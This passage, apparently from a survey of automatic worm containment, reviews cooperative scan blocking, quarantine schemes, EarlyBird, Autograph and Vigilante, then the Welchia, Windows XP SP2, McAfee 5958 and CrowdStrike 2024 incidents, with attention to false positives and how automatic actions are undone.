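| 0.00003 | 7,400 | 23,000 |
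| 0.0001 | 2,200 | 6,900 |
| 0.0003 | 740 | 2,300 |

With the largest θ, the turning point comes when the worm has infected just over 2 percent of the vulnerable machines. Without cooperation, an outbreak that took hold would infect about 37 percent of them, by the same equation used for the final size of an outbreak under late blacklisting.

The simulations showed the same pattern. Cooperation hardly changed the density at which outbreaks began to grow, because a small outbreak causes too few blocks to affect the threshold. Above that density, cooperation greatly reduced the share of machines the worm infected.

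The simulation assumed that warnings arrived instantly, which favours the defence. If a device sent a separate message to each of the 512 cells, a worm that scanned as fast as the device sent messages could try an average of 256 addresses before a warning took effect. Broadcasting one message to every cell would be faster, but frequent false alarms could then burden the whole network. Weaver and colleagues preferred that each device remember which cells a machine had recently contacted and warn those first, since the worm was most likely to have reached them. They also wanted to reserve network capacity for warnings, so that an attacker could not flood the channel before releasing a worm.

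### Cooperative collapse

The devices cannot distinguish a mistaken block elsewhere from a correct one. A false alarm lowers every device's threshold, which puts some healthy machines over the new limit, and blocking them lowers the threshold again. Weaver and colleagues called the runaway form of this cycle "cooperative collapse". Even without a worm, it could end with the devices blocking all new connections between cells.

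The Berkeley counts show how a collapse might begin. Suppose that each block lowered the threshold by 20 percent. Blocking the three healthy machines with counts above ten would lower it from 10 to 5.1. The devices would then block the other three machines on the list, whose counts were 8, 6 and 6, and the threshold would fall to 2.6. An idle computer that tried to contact three switched-off machines would then exceed it. Blocks also cause new failures, because when a device blocks a name server, lookups from other cells go unanswered and may count against the machines that sent them.

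With θ at 0.0003, the same three false alarms would lower the threshold only from 10 to 9.99. Weaver and colleagues therefore thought an accidental collapse unlikely at the values they simulated. But they had no internal traffic data from which to estimate how many healthy machines would sit just below the limit, and their simulations included no healthy traffic.

An attacker who controlled machines in several cells could also provoke a collapse by making them scan, because the devices would respond as if a worm were spreading fast. At the largest simulated θ, it would take about 2,300 blocked addresses to halve the threshold, more than a third as many as the laboratory had machines. Forging sender addresses would make this much easier, because one machine could get other addresses in its cell blocked. With 256 addresses to a cell, one such machine in each of ten cells might be enough. Weaver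 and colleagues noted that switches can be set to prevent such forgery.

They suggested several ways to limit the damage:

- **A fixed threshold for warnings.** A device could block machines at the lowered threshold but warn others only about machines that exceeded the original one. Blocks caused by earlier warnings would then cause no further warnings. This breaks the accidental chain, but an attacker's machines can simply scan enough to exceed the original threshold.
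- **A minimum threshold.** The devices could refuse to go below a certain limit, whatever the warnings. With a minimum of five, the system could still stop the worm in the example at densities of up to 40 percent, and on the Berkeley traffic it would have blocked six healthy machines. In a denser network the worm would keep spreading, though more slowly.
- **Warnings that expire.** The threshold could drift back to normal over time, so that a few false alarms did no lasting harm. A patient worm could take advantage of this by staying quiet until the devices relaxed.

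Weaver and colleagues left the choice of a minimum open because it involves a tradeoff between keeping service running and limiting the worm more firmly. They also wrote that a company could not know how vulnerable it was to a deliberately caused collapse until someone developed better models of cooperation.

### Short quarantines with automatic release

In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) accepted that detectors would often be wrong and tried to limit the harm from each mistake. Their system blocks a machine as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious, closing only the affected port if possible. It releases the machine after a short, fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. They called the principle "assume guilty before proven innocent" and compared it to the quarantines used against SARS, a respiratory disease that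 spread that year.

In one simulation, a worm scanned as fast as Slammer, and 75,000 machines were vulnerable to it. The detector took an average of five seconds to catch an infected machine and raised two false alarms a day for each healthy one. Every quarantine lasted ten seconds.

A healthy machine therefore lost about 20 seconds a day. An infected machine alternated between five seconds of scanning and ten seconds of quarantine, so it could scan only a third of the time. The contact rate fell to about a third of its original value, and the doubling time rose from about 10 seconds to nearly 30. The worm still infected every vulnerable machine, but it took roughly six minutes instead of two to reach half of them.

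The worm spread because the system automatically released infected machines from quarantine. If the system had kept them there, each would have infected only about 0.35 others in the five seconds before it was caught, and the outbreak would have died out. But people would then have had to clear every false alarm before the machine could be used again, and 75,000 machines with two false alarms a day each would produce 150,000 a day.

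A longer quarantine would slow the worm but also cut off healthy machines for longer. To stretch the worm's doubling time to an hour, each quarantine would have to last about 37 minutes, and every healthy machine would be cut off for more than an hour a day.

Zou and colleagues hoped that the extra time would help people clean infected machines. The outbreak dies out if people clean machines fast enough, and quarantine gives them longer to do so. In this example, however, the time allowed per machine rises only from about 14 seconds to about 37. The short quarantine would be more useful against a slower worm. A worm like Code Red, which took about six hours to reach half of its victims, would have taken about eighteen with quarantine.

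Zou and colleagues kept the quarantine time and the detector's sensitivity constant. They wanted a later version to quarantine machines for longer, and on weaker evidence, as an outbreak grew worse. If that version measured the outbreak by its own alarms, false alarms could make it stricter and so cause more false alarms, the same problem that cooperating scan blockers have.

### Group warnings and rate limiting

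Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, at the research institute SRI International and the University of California, Davis, tried another way to gain time for warnings. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* combined a rate limit with a warning system called Friends. Both ran in the gateway that connects each local network to the others.

The rate limit let each machine contact ten outside addresses per unit of simulated time and dropped any further attempts. In the Friends system, each gateway chose a group of others to exchange warnings with. Every warning raised a gateway's suspicion score, which fell by one in each time step. The gateway began to filter the worm's traffic after two or more warnings had raised the score to a threshold that depended on the size of the group, and it stopped when the score had decayed.

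The simulated network had 100 gateways with ten machines behind each, and all 1,000 machines were vulnerable. The fastest worm sent 1,000 scans per time unit to random addresses. At that speed, an infected machine found about 15 victims in its first time unit.

Porras and colleagues found that with warnings alone, the gateways coordinated their defence only after the worm had infected 80 percent of the machines. The rate limit alone greatly delayed the worm but did not stop it. With both in place, an infected machine needed six or seven time units on average to find a victim, and the warnings spread in time to keep the worm from gaining a significant foothold.

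Combining warnings with a rate limit did not help against every worm. At 100 scans per time unit, warnings alone worked slightly better, because the gateways detected the worm by its scans and the rate limit suppressed many of them. A worm that made only ten scans stayed within the limit. The rate limit did almost nothing against a worm that aimed 90 percent of its scans at its own local network, because few scans crossed a gateway.

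The 600 simulation runs contained no ordinary traffic, so they could not measure false alarms. The design is safer than a shared, falling threshold in one respect, because a warning can make a gateway filter traffic but doesn't make it quicker to send its own warnings. Porras and colleagues also mentioned a possible extension in which warnings would tighten the rate limit, and they considered having gateways treat breaches of the limit as signs of a worm. Combining the two would make collapse possible again.

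### How many warnings to wait for

Requiring several warnings protects a group from one faulty detector, but the worm can keep spreading while the warnings accumulate. *Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense* (Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari, 2005) examines this trade-off using software that checks every possible sequence of events instead of simulating a sample. Checking every sequence limited the researchers to nine local networks. They assumed that filters worked perfectly and that each infected network could infect at most one other per time step.

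If one warning was enough to start filtering and the networks shared warnings, no worm could infect them all. If two or more were needed, a worm could, except in some cases where all or nearly all of the networks belonged to the same group. One winning strategy was to first infect networks that did not warn each other, and then attack the rest together. Another was to pause after each infection until suspicion had decayed. Briesemeister and colleagues suggested changing the groups at random and making the decay less predictable, so that a worm could not be designed to exploit them.

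If a group of devices acts on a single warning, one false warning can shut it down. Kannan, Subramanian and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing Cooperative Containment of Fast Scanning Worms*, measured how much protection is lost by waiting for more warnings in a network the size of the Internet. In their model, 100,000 networks each had a firewall that noticed an infection behind it after 0.2 seconds on average and then warned others. The worm could infect nearly every vulnerable machine in 0.6 seconds if nothing stopped it. Raising the number of firewalls that had to report an infection from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of networks that escaped by as much as 30 percent, a larger effect than that of any other setting they tested.

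Kannan and colleagues let a firewall report only its own infection, and had the receiver check who had sent the report. This prevents an attacker from accusing other networks or forging their warnings, but it does not show that the report is true, because a malicious firewall can send traffic that looks just like a worm's. They therefore required more reports than an attacker was likely to control. In a system called Vigilante, each warning instead included proof that the receiver could test.

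## Vigilante: machine-made warnings that each receiver can check

A content filter can stop every copy of a worm at once, but the Internet Quarantine simulations left only about two hours to write one for a worm like Code Red and under two minutes for one like Slammer. Analysts needed hours or days to write filters by hand. A program could write them faster, but a network receiving a filter from a stranger's program would need some reason to believe that the filter blocked a worm and not ordinary traffic.

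### Filters taken from repeated traffic

Singh and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built EarlyBird, a program that writes filters by watching a network's traffic. A spreading worm sends the same bytes from many machines to many others, which ordinary programs rarely do. EarlyBird examines 40-byte strings. When a string has appeared about three times within a minute on the same port, it starts counting the addresses that send and receive the string. It writes a filter for the string when the count reaches roughly 30 senders and 30 receivers.

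EarlyBird tracks only about one string in 64 so that it can keep up with the traffic. A worm the size of Slammer contains 337 strings, so EarlyBird would miss all of them in only about one outbreak in 200.

Lower thresholds detect worms faster but produce more false positives. EarlyBird identified Slammer within one second when it required only two senders and two receivers, and within five seconds when it required 30 of each. But at the lower threshold, more than 1,000 strings qualified within ten minutes, most of them probably harmless. At the higher threshold, only five or six qualified, and two of those belonged to live worms.

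These times come from 2004, when thousands of machines infected with Slammer were still sending probes. In a new outbreak, EarlyBird would first need probes from enough infected machines to reach its network. A machine sending 4,000 random probes a second reaches a network of 65,536 addresses about once every 16 seconds. If the worm started on one machine and doubled every 8.5 seconds, a sensor on such a network would receive its first probe from a thirtieth machine after about 50 seconds, when the worm had infected about 70 machines. That would leave about 30 seconds to install the filter everywhere else and hold the worm to 1 percent.

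EarlyBird ran on part of the San Diego campus network for eight months. It produced filters for the worms Blaster, MyDoom and Kibvu.B hours or days before anyone else published any. Kibvu.B spread so slowly that it took 40 minutes to reach 30 addresses on the monitored network. Singh and colleagues describe using these results to help the network's staff find infected machines.

Over 99 percent of the false positives were standard lines that mail and web programs put at the start of their messages. EarlyBird found more than 2,000 variants of these lines. Singh and colleagues warned that mistakenly blocking even part of the web's traffic could be disastrous, and they added a list of strings that EarlyBird must never block. Spam and popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which many machines send pieces of the same file to many others, also triggered EarlyBird.

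*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) first picks out senders whose connection attempts have failed, because a scanning worm's attempts usually fail. It then examines only the traffic from those senders and makes filters from the strings that recur most often. Autograph handles only TCP, so it could not have caught Slammer.

A single monitor may take a long time to collect samples of a worm. Kim and Karp simulated a worm like Code Red and placed monitors in 63 networks, 1 percent of those with vulnerable machines. A typical monitor needed more than 9,000 seconds to collect five copies of the worm, and by then the worm had infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. The fastest monitor needed just under 4,000 seconds, when less than 1 percent were infected. When the monitors shared the addresses that were scanning, the time fell to about 1,500 seconds.

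Kim and Karp also mixed simulated worm traffic with a day's web traffic from a research laboratory. With one choice of settings, Autograph produced a filter before the worm had infected 2 percent of the vulnerable machines, and none of its filters matched harmless traffic. Kim and Karp did not claim that the same settings would work elsewhere.

### Poisoned samples

Both programs learn from traffic that an attacker can influence. An attacker who controls enough machines could make them send a harmless string to many addresses, and EarlyBird would write a filter to block it. Every network that installed the filter would block legitimate messages containing that string. In a longer version of *Vigilante* (2008), Costa and colleagues call such mistakes malicious false positives and list them as a weakness of several systems of this kind.

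An attacker can also try to keep the program from learning a useful filter, most easily with a polymorphic worm, which keeps changing its code. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song used filters made of several short strings against such worms, because they reasoned that some parts of an attack must stay the same for it to work. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) then showed that a worm's author, who writes the samples the program learns from, can plant misleading material in them so that it learns a poor filter. Costa and colleagues cite another attack from the same year, in which fake suspicious traffic kept Polygraph from reliably producing useful filters.

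One partial defense is a list of forbidden filters, which protects common harmless strings from being blocked, but only those that somebody thought to include. Kim and Karp worried that an attacker could forge a victim's address on scans, so that Autograph would treat the victim's ordinary traffic as suspicious. They proposed that the monitor answer each connection request and count only the senders that complete the connection, since a sender with a forged address never receives the answer. An attacker can still send misleading traffic from machines it controls.

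### From an attack to an alert

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) derives filters from the program under attack instead of from the traffic. The worm's author controls the messages but not the program, and the program determines which messages can do harm.

Their system starts with a detector, a machine that runs a modified copy of a program such as SQL Server. The machine's owner doesn't need to use the program for anything, so normally nobody should contact it. The detector marks every byte that arrives from the network and follows it as the program copies it around memory. It raises an alarm if network data is about to do any of the following:

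- determine which instruction the program runs next;
- run as an instruction itself;
- supply a critical value, such as the name of another program to start.

Slammer's overlong query, for example, overwrote the return address, which tells the program where to continue after finishing a routine. This let the worm redirect the program to the worm's code.

Tracking every byte made three server programs respond 38 to 51 times more slowly, so a busy server could not run the detector. The detector also occasionally raised false alarms. Vigilante tolerates both problems because a few otherwise idle machines can run the detector for everyone, and each receiver checks the warnings they send.

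After an alarm, the detector generates what Costa and colleagues call a self-certifying alert. The alert identifies the vulnerable program, contains the messages that attack it, and specifies which bytes in them take control. The alert for Slammer is 457 bytes long, including the worm's 376-byte message. It marks the bytes starting at position 97 as the ones that determine where SQL Server jumps.

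### Checking the alert and writing the filter

Each receiver keeps a spare copy of its network programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates whatever runs inside it. To check the Slammer alert, the receiver replaces the bytes at position 97 with the address of a small harmless function and sends the message to the spare copy of SQL Server. If the function runs, this shows that an attacker could have made the server run other code. If it doesn't run within a set time, the receiver discards the alert. Either way, the receiver deletes the virtual machine and starts a fresh one.

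A receiver that has confirmed an alert generates its own filter. It replays the attack and records every condition that the message had to meet for the program to follow the path to the takeover. The filter drops messages that meet all those conditions, some of which the attack may not need. For Slammer, for example, this filter requires a longer run of nonzero bytes than the attack does, so it would miss a version with a shorter message. The receiver therefore also generates a more general filter with fewer conditions.

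The general filter for Slammer checks that the first byte is 4 and that no zero byte appears before the end of the part that overwrites the return address. It ignores the worm's code, so a version with rewritten code would not get past it. Costa and colleagues found that it caught every variation of the attack and no harmless messages. The general filter for Code Red is weaker, because a version with certain other characters in its padding could get through.

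If a message matches the general filter but not the exact one, the receiver passes it to the slow detector instead of dropping it. A harmless message is delayed, and a harmful one produces a new alert that the receiver can use to broaden its exact filter.

### Measured times

Costa and colleagues connected five machines in a chain, with a detector at one end and a vulnerable machine at the other. They attacked the detector with Slammer, Code Red and Blaster (a 2003 worm that exploited a service built into Windows).

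| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector writes the alert | 18 ms | 206 ms | 2,667 ms |
| One machine checks it | 10 ms | 18 ms | 75 ms |
| From attack to confirmed alert at the last machine | 79 ms | 305 ms | 3,044 ms |
| Last machine writes its filter | 24 ms | 273 ms | 3,402 ms |

The last two rows add up to about a tenth of a second for Slammer and six and a half seconds for Code Red. Installing the finished filter took less than half a millisecond and did not require a restart. The receiver can pause the vulnerable program as soon as it has confirmed the alert, so the worm cannot get in while the receiver writes the filter. The installed filters and the code that intercepts messages for them used at most about 2 percent of the processor's time.

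The five machines were on one local network. To test the system at a larger scale, Costa and colleagues simulated 500,000 machines, of which 75,000 were vulnerable to Slammer. When one in 1,000 of the vulnerable machines was a detector, the worm infected less than 5 percent of the rest. An alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all of the vulnerable machines.

A short calculation gives nearly the same result. With one detector per 1,000 machines, the worm finds about 1,000 machines on average before it hits a detector, or 1.3 percent of the total. The simulated worm had a contact rate of 0.117 per second, so during the next 2.5 seconds it grows by a factor of

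e^(0.117 × 2.5) ≈ 1.34,

which brings the share to about 1.8 percent. In one outbreak in ten, the worm is lucky enough to find about 2,300 machines first, and the share reaches about 4 percent.

Most of these infections happen before the worm reaches a detector, so faster alerts would prevent few of them. Adding detectors would help more. With one per 100 machines, the average infected share falls to about 0.2 percent.

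Vigilante worked less well against a worm that spread eight times as fast as the simulated Slammer, doubling its infections about every second. The flash worm that Staniford and colleagues simulated, which reached most of its targets in half a second, would have finished spreading before the alert arrived.

### Why one alert is enough

A Vigilante receiver can act on the first alert it gets, even from an unknown sender, because it can verify the alert with its own test. The firewalls that Kannan and colleagues studied could not verify individual reports, so they had to wait for many.

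Testing also stops false alarms from spreading, because machines forward only the alerts they have confirmed. Cooperating scan blockers have no such check, so their false alarms can build into a cooperative collapse. Each receiver tests the alert on its own version of the program with its own settings, so a machine that the attack cannot harm does not install a filter.

Vigilante still relies on a trusted central authority to decide which machines may join its alert network. Each machine needs a certificate from this authority. Without this requirement, an attacker could join under thousands of names and surround other machines with its own. The authority does not have to judge any alert and can stay offline during an outbreak.

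### What the test cannot check

The test works because the receiver's harmless function runs when an attack takes control of the program, and that sign is unmistakable. Many harmful actions have no such sign. An email worm may spread because a person opens an attachment, and a program may delete files that its user has permission to delete. Replaying the action would show what the program did, but not whether anyone wanted it. Vigilante also rejects some true alerts. The 2005 version could not confirm an attack if the program converted the crucial bytes into another form before using them, or if success depended on the exact timing of the program's tasks.

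Checking alerts takes work, and an attacker can exploit this by sending false ones. A receiver may spend longer on a false alert than on a true one because it has to wait for the time limit to expire. Costa and colleagues therefore limited how many alerts a machine would check from each neighbour, and made it ignore recent duplicates and attacks that its filters already blocked. Their simulations left out the limit per neighbour and had every infected machine send a constant stream of false alerts. Detectors on one machine in 1,000 still kept Slammer infections below 5 percent. False alerts did more damage when each check took longer, and the tests covered check times of up to one second.

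A true alert can be dangerous too, because it contains most of what somebody needs to build a worm. Costa and colleagues considered this risk limited because the new worm would have to compete with one already spreading. That argument is weaker if a detector catches a single attack on a flaw that no worm has used yet. The alert would then give the attack method to everyone who received it, including people whose machines could not yet verify the alert or block the attack.

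### Little use outside research

None of these systems appears to have come into wide use. EarlyBird monitored part of one campus, Kim and Karp tested Autograph on recorded traffic, and eWeek reported that Microsoft Research had shown a Vigilante prototype at TechFest, the company's annual research fair. Costa and colleagues had predicted that people would not widely deploy automatic containment unless it almost never blocked harmless traffic. Vigilante came close to that standard in their tests, but it also needed many computer owners to keep a virtual machine running to check alerts, and someone to run the network that delivered them. The simulations used 1,000 dedicated machines for that network. Costa and colleagues suggested that a company like Akamai, which already distributed updates for antivirus firms, could provide something similar.

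## Automatic responses in everyday use: Welchia, Windows XP, McAfee and CrowdStrike

The automatic responses that did reach large numbers of machines were simpler than Vigilante. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that patched other people's computers. In 2004 Microsoft built a connection limit into Windows XP. Antivirus companies were also selling programs that act on files automatically, following rules the companies send over the Internet. In 2010 a faulty rule from McAfee disabled Windows machines, and in 2024 one from CrowdStrike crashed millions of them.

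### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

On 11 August 2003, Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm appeared that removed Blaster. Antivirus companies called it Welchia or Nachi. According to a Microsoft support article, it exploited the same flaw as Blaster and another in the IIS 5.0 web server, so it could still infect a server patched only against Blaster.

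According to a description by the security company Symantec, published by ITWeb, Welchia then deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download Microsoft's patch from the Windows Update site, installed it and restarted the machine. To find more machines, it sent pings, which are short messages used to check whether there is a machine at an address. It also installed a small file server on each machine it infected, according to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*.

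The pings caused most of the damage. On 19 August, Pearson (2003) relayed reports in *Urgent* that networks at several universities were seriously degraded and that some of the universities had temporarily blocked all traffic of the type that pings use. Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) described high volumes of 92-byte pings from machines inside and outside its customers' networks. In Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Symantec reported severe disruption inside large companies, where some employees could not reach critical systems and administrators could not proceed with removing Blaster.

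Smarter MSP, a trade blog, reports that Welchia shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system on 18 August, disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. It adds that the Navy's system had never been infected by Blaster, the worm Welchia was written to remove. The blog gets Welchia's name wrong, so its details are less reliable than the notices from that week.

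A worm that repairs machines has to search for them just as a harmful worm does, and its probes use the same network capacity whether or not they find anything to repair. Welchia's author had no way to recall it. The worm was reportedly programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004, four and a half months after its release. Until then, owners had to remove it themselves or block its traffic.

Welchia closed the flaw on machines where the patch installed correctly, and the patch stayed after the worm was gone. But owners could not choose when to patch, and some had reasons to wait. Hospitals and banks that tested every change first would have received a patch they had not tested and an unplanned restart.

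### The connection limit in Windows XP

Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP in August 2004. It limited how many incomplete outgoing TCP connections a machine could have at once, meaning connections still waiting for the other side to reply (Andersen and Abella, 2004, *Network Protection Technologies*). Once a machine reached the limit, Windows queued further attempts, released them at a fixed rate, and recorded event 4226 in the system log.

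A scanning worm's unanswered attempts therefore pile up, while a program that contacts working machines normally doesn't reach the limit. Like the virus throttle, the Windows limit delayed connections without judging what the program was doing, but it had no equivalent of the throttle's block at 100 waiting requests.

Users agreed that the limit was ten but disagreed about what it applied to. SpeedGuide's *Additional XP SP2 tweaks* (2004) describes it as ten connection attempts per second. A contributor to CodeProject, a site for programmers, describes it as ten incomplete attempts at a time, which fits Microsoft's description better.

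The difference matters a great deal for a worm like Code Red, which sent about 11 probes a second. A limit of ten a second would hardly have slowed it. If the limit is ten incomplete attempts at a time, and each one lasts w seconds before the machine gives up, the worm can try at most

10/w addresses a second.

Windows XP normally gave up on an unanswered connection attempt after about 21 seconds, so the limit would hold each infected machine to roughly one address every two seconds. If all 360,000 vulnerable machines had the limit, the number of infected machines would double about every five hours instead of every 14 minutes. But a worm that abandoned each attempt after one second could still try ten addresses a second, ignoring any further delay from the queue. The limit did not apply to UDP, so it would not have slowed Slammer.

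There is little evidence that the limit worked. EventTracker's *Event Id 4226* quotes a developer who worked on the feature, apparently at Microsoft, and who wrote that Sasser, a worm from earlier in 2004, would have taken much longer to spread with the limit in place. The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the limit's effect in a real outbreak.

The limit also slowed some legitimate programs. Microsoft warned that port scanners, which administrators use to look for open services, might run more slowly. File-sharing programs also slowed down because they try to contact many home computers, some of which are switched off. gHacks' *EventID 4226* lists slow downloads and timeouts as the usual signs, in Windows Vista as well as XP. In *TCP/IP connection limits*, Caine (2005) asked other database users about dropped connections that came with event 4226 and suspected an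 overloaded network. This is possible because slow replies leave more connections incomplete.

The effect was easy to undo. Microsoft advised users to stop the program responsible for the failing connections. Many users preferred to remove the limit, and SpeedGuide explained how within six weeks of the service pack's release. A malicious program with enough control over the machine could have made the same change.

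In 2009, Microsoft turned the limit off by default in Windows 7 and the second service pack for Vista. Microsoft's *Event ID 4226* still documents the warning for Windows Server 2008 R2, which came out the same year.

### McAfee's update 5958

Antivirus programs compare files with a list of patterns found in known malware. When a file matches, the program can delete it or quarantine it, which prevents it from running but lets the owner restore it. McAfee regularly sent its customers new lists, and its programs acted on them without waiting for anyone's approval.

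At 13:00 UTC on 21 April 2010, McAfee released list 5958. It contained a pattern for the virus W32/Wecorl.a that also matched svchost.exe, a standard Windows file that runs many of the system's services. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) reported that the mistake affected Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Marcho (2010), of Microsoft, warned that quarantining the file would make the machine restart repeatedly. Other machines stayed on but lost their network connection.

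Krebs on Security (2010) reported that a thread of complaints on McAfee's support forum had begun at 9:54 that morning, 54 minutes after the release if that is Eastern time, like the other times in the article. By early afternoon the thread had more than 27,000 views. McAfee then issued a statement, and the version in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* also says that the company had withdrawn the update. Krebs on Security posted what appears to be the same statement at 13:56. If so, McAfee withdrew the update less than five hours after releasing it.

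Many companies used a McAfee program, ePolicyOrchestrator, to send new lists to all their machines. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* found that this program had apparently spread the faulty list faster. The program could not undo the damage because the machines that needed the correction had lost their network connection.

People therefore had to repair each machine in person. BetaNews' *One very false positive* describes a method that David Blankenship, an IT specialist whose company was affected, published before McAfee had a repair tool. The user copied svchost.exe from a Windows installation disc to a CD, started the broken machine in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows for repairs) and put the file back. A USB stick might not work, because the missing file could disable the USB ports too.

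ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* describes McAfee's own tool, which first suppressed the faulty detection so that the antivirus program would not immediately quarantine the restored file. The tool then looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders. If it found none, it tried to restore the original from quarantine, and the user restarted the machine.

McAfee did not say how many machines were affected. It put the share of business customers affected at less than half of one percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. A single customer may own thousands of machines, so this figure gives little indication of the total. McAfee's chief executive, David DeWalt, acknowledged that some outages were lengthy, and the company offered to repay customers' reasonable repair costs.

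### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon to companies and governments. Falcon runs software called a sensor on each protected machine, and part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can crash the whole machine, not just one program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes the sensor's code from its "Rapid Response Content", files that describe behaviour the sensor should look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a new file to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Although this file was meant to collect data rather than contain an attack, the same channel also delivers Falcon's rules for blocking programs, so a faulty blocking rule could cause a similar failure.

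According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault was that the definition for this type of rule called for 21 values but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor had never needed to read it, but one of the new rules required a particular value there. The next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The program that checked new files before release had approved this one because it also expected 21 values.

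CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Machines that were offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, more than fifty times the peak rate of Code Red.

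The outage grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency telephone lines. At a hearing printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in startup, so a machine could restart, read the faulty file and crash again. At first, administrators had to start machines in safe mode and remove the file by hand. Representative Mike Ezell pointed out that a rural office might wait days for someone to do this.

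*Lesson's Learned from July 19th, 2024* (Vrdoljak and Haberny, 2025) reports that some machines recovered by themselves after several restarts. They had probably stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft released a repair tool for USB sticks on 20 July. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July and extended it to all customers' environments by the next day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified that most of the recovery came from this automated process. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99 percent of the usual number of sensors were online, which is within the normal weekly variation.

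### Why the update skipped staged release

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a few machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code this way, installing new versions on its own machines, then on those of customers who had volunteered, before offering them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

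Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike sent Rapid Response Content to all customers "in one session". He explained that the company had not treated these files as code because they contained only configuration information. They were also meant to keep up with new threats, and CrowdStrike released ten to twelve of them a day. Holding each one back for the weeks that a cautious software release can take would have made it too late for that.

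CrowdStrike also trusted its checks. The new type of rule had passed a stress test in March, four rules of that type had since worked without trouble, and the company had used its validation process for about ten years. But none of this had tested a rule that required a particular value in the 21st position.

The files determined what a program in the kernel would do next, so calling them configuration did not make them safer. Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec had crashed customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007, and had then begun releasing updates in stages, taken code out of the kernel and built a way to restore machines automatically. Meyers said he did not believe that treating content as code was an industry standard, but Swalwell's account suggests that at least one competitor had come close to doing so years earlier.

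Any wait between the stages of a staged release adds to the reaction time R. An hour's wait would use up half of the two hours that Moore and colleagues allowed for filtering a worm like Code Red. For a worm like Slammer, with a deadline of about 90 seconds, even a two-minute wait would be too long.

The update of 19 July was not very urgent, since it only collected data on techniques attackers might be using. The fault was easy to see, because machines crashed the next time the sensor had to apply the rule. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one percent of the affected machines and still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

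### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. The sensor now checks the length of its list before reading from it, and the company tests every new rule in the software that will interpret it. CrowdStrike also began releasing content in stages, starting with its own machines. Customers can choose to receive it early, at the general release, later or not at all. Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even for an urgent threat, so a customer who delays updates for safety will also get a rule against a fast worm late.

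CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. The sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to safe mode without human help. An automated system moves each release from one group of machines to the next based on measurements of how well the update is working, and customers can lock a machine to a particular version of the content. These are the company's own descriptions. The crash recovery feature matters most because recovery took ten days in 2024, but it would take another fault as serious as that one to really test it.

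Swalwell asked why CrowdStrike worked in the kernel, since a failure outside it would normally stop only one application. Meyers answered that a security program needs kernel access to see everything on the machine, block threats and notice when an attacker tries to disable it. A defence in the kernel is harder for an attacker to disable, but an error in it can stop the whole machine.

Microsoft has been working on a compromise, a platform on which security products could run outside the kernel. *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (SecurityWeek, 2025) reported plans for a private preview. *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, November 2026) reported that Microsoft was opening the platform, with dates in 2027 for Defender, ESET and CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike wrote in 2025 that kernel access remained critical,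 but that it would adopt alternatives that worked equally well.

### Undoing a mistaken action

The four responses differ most in how people could undo them.

| Response | Action | How the effect ended | Staged release | Could it block its own repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | Removed Blaster, installed a patch, kept scanning | Owners removed it; set to delete itself after 4.5 months | No | Partly, by congesting networks |
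| Windows XP limit, 2004 | Delayed connections | Queue cleared once the program stopped | Owners installed it gradually, with a service pack | No |
| McAfee 5958, 2010 | Quarantined a Windows file | People restored the file on each machine | Apparently not | Yes, by cutting off the network |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Crashed the machine | By hand, then largely by automated repair | For code, but not for content | Yes, by crashing at startup |

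Quarantine is meant to be reversible, and McAfee's often left the file on the disk. But restoring the file remotely required a network connection, which the machine had lost when the file was removed. CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready after 78 minutes but could not deliver it to machines that crashed before they could download it. A cooperative collapse among scan blockers could cause the same problem if the devices blocked the connections that administrators needed to reset them. Designers therefore need to check that the means of undoing an automatic action will still work after the action has gone wrong.

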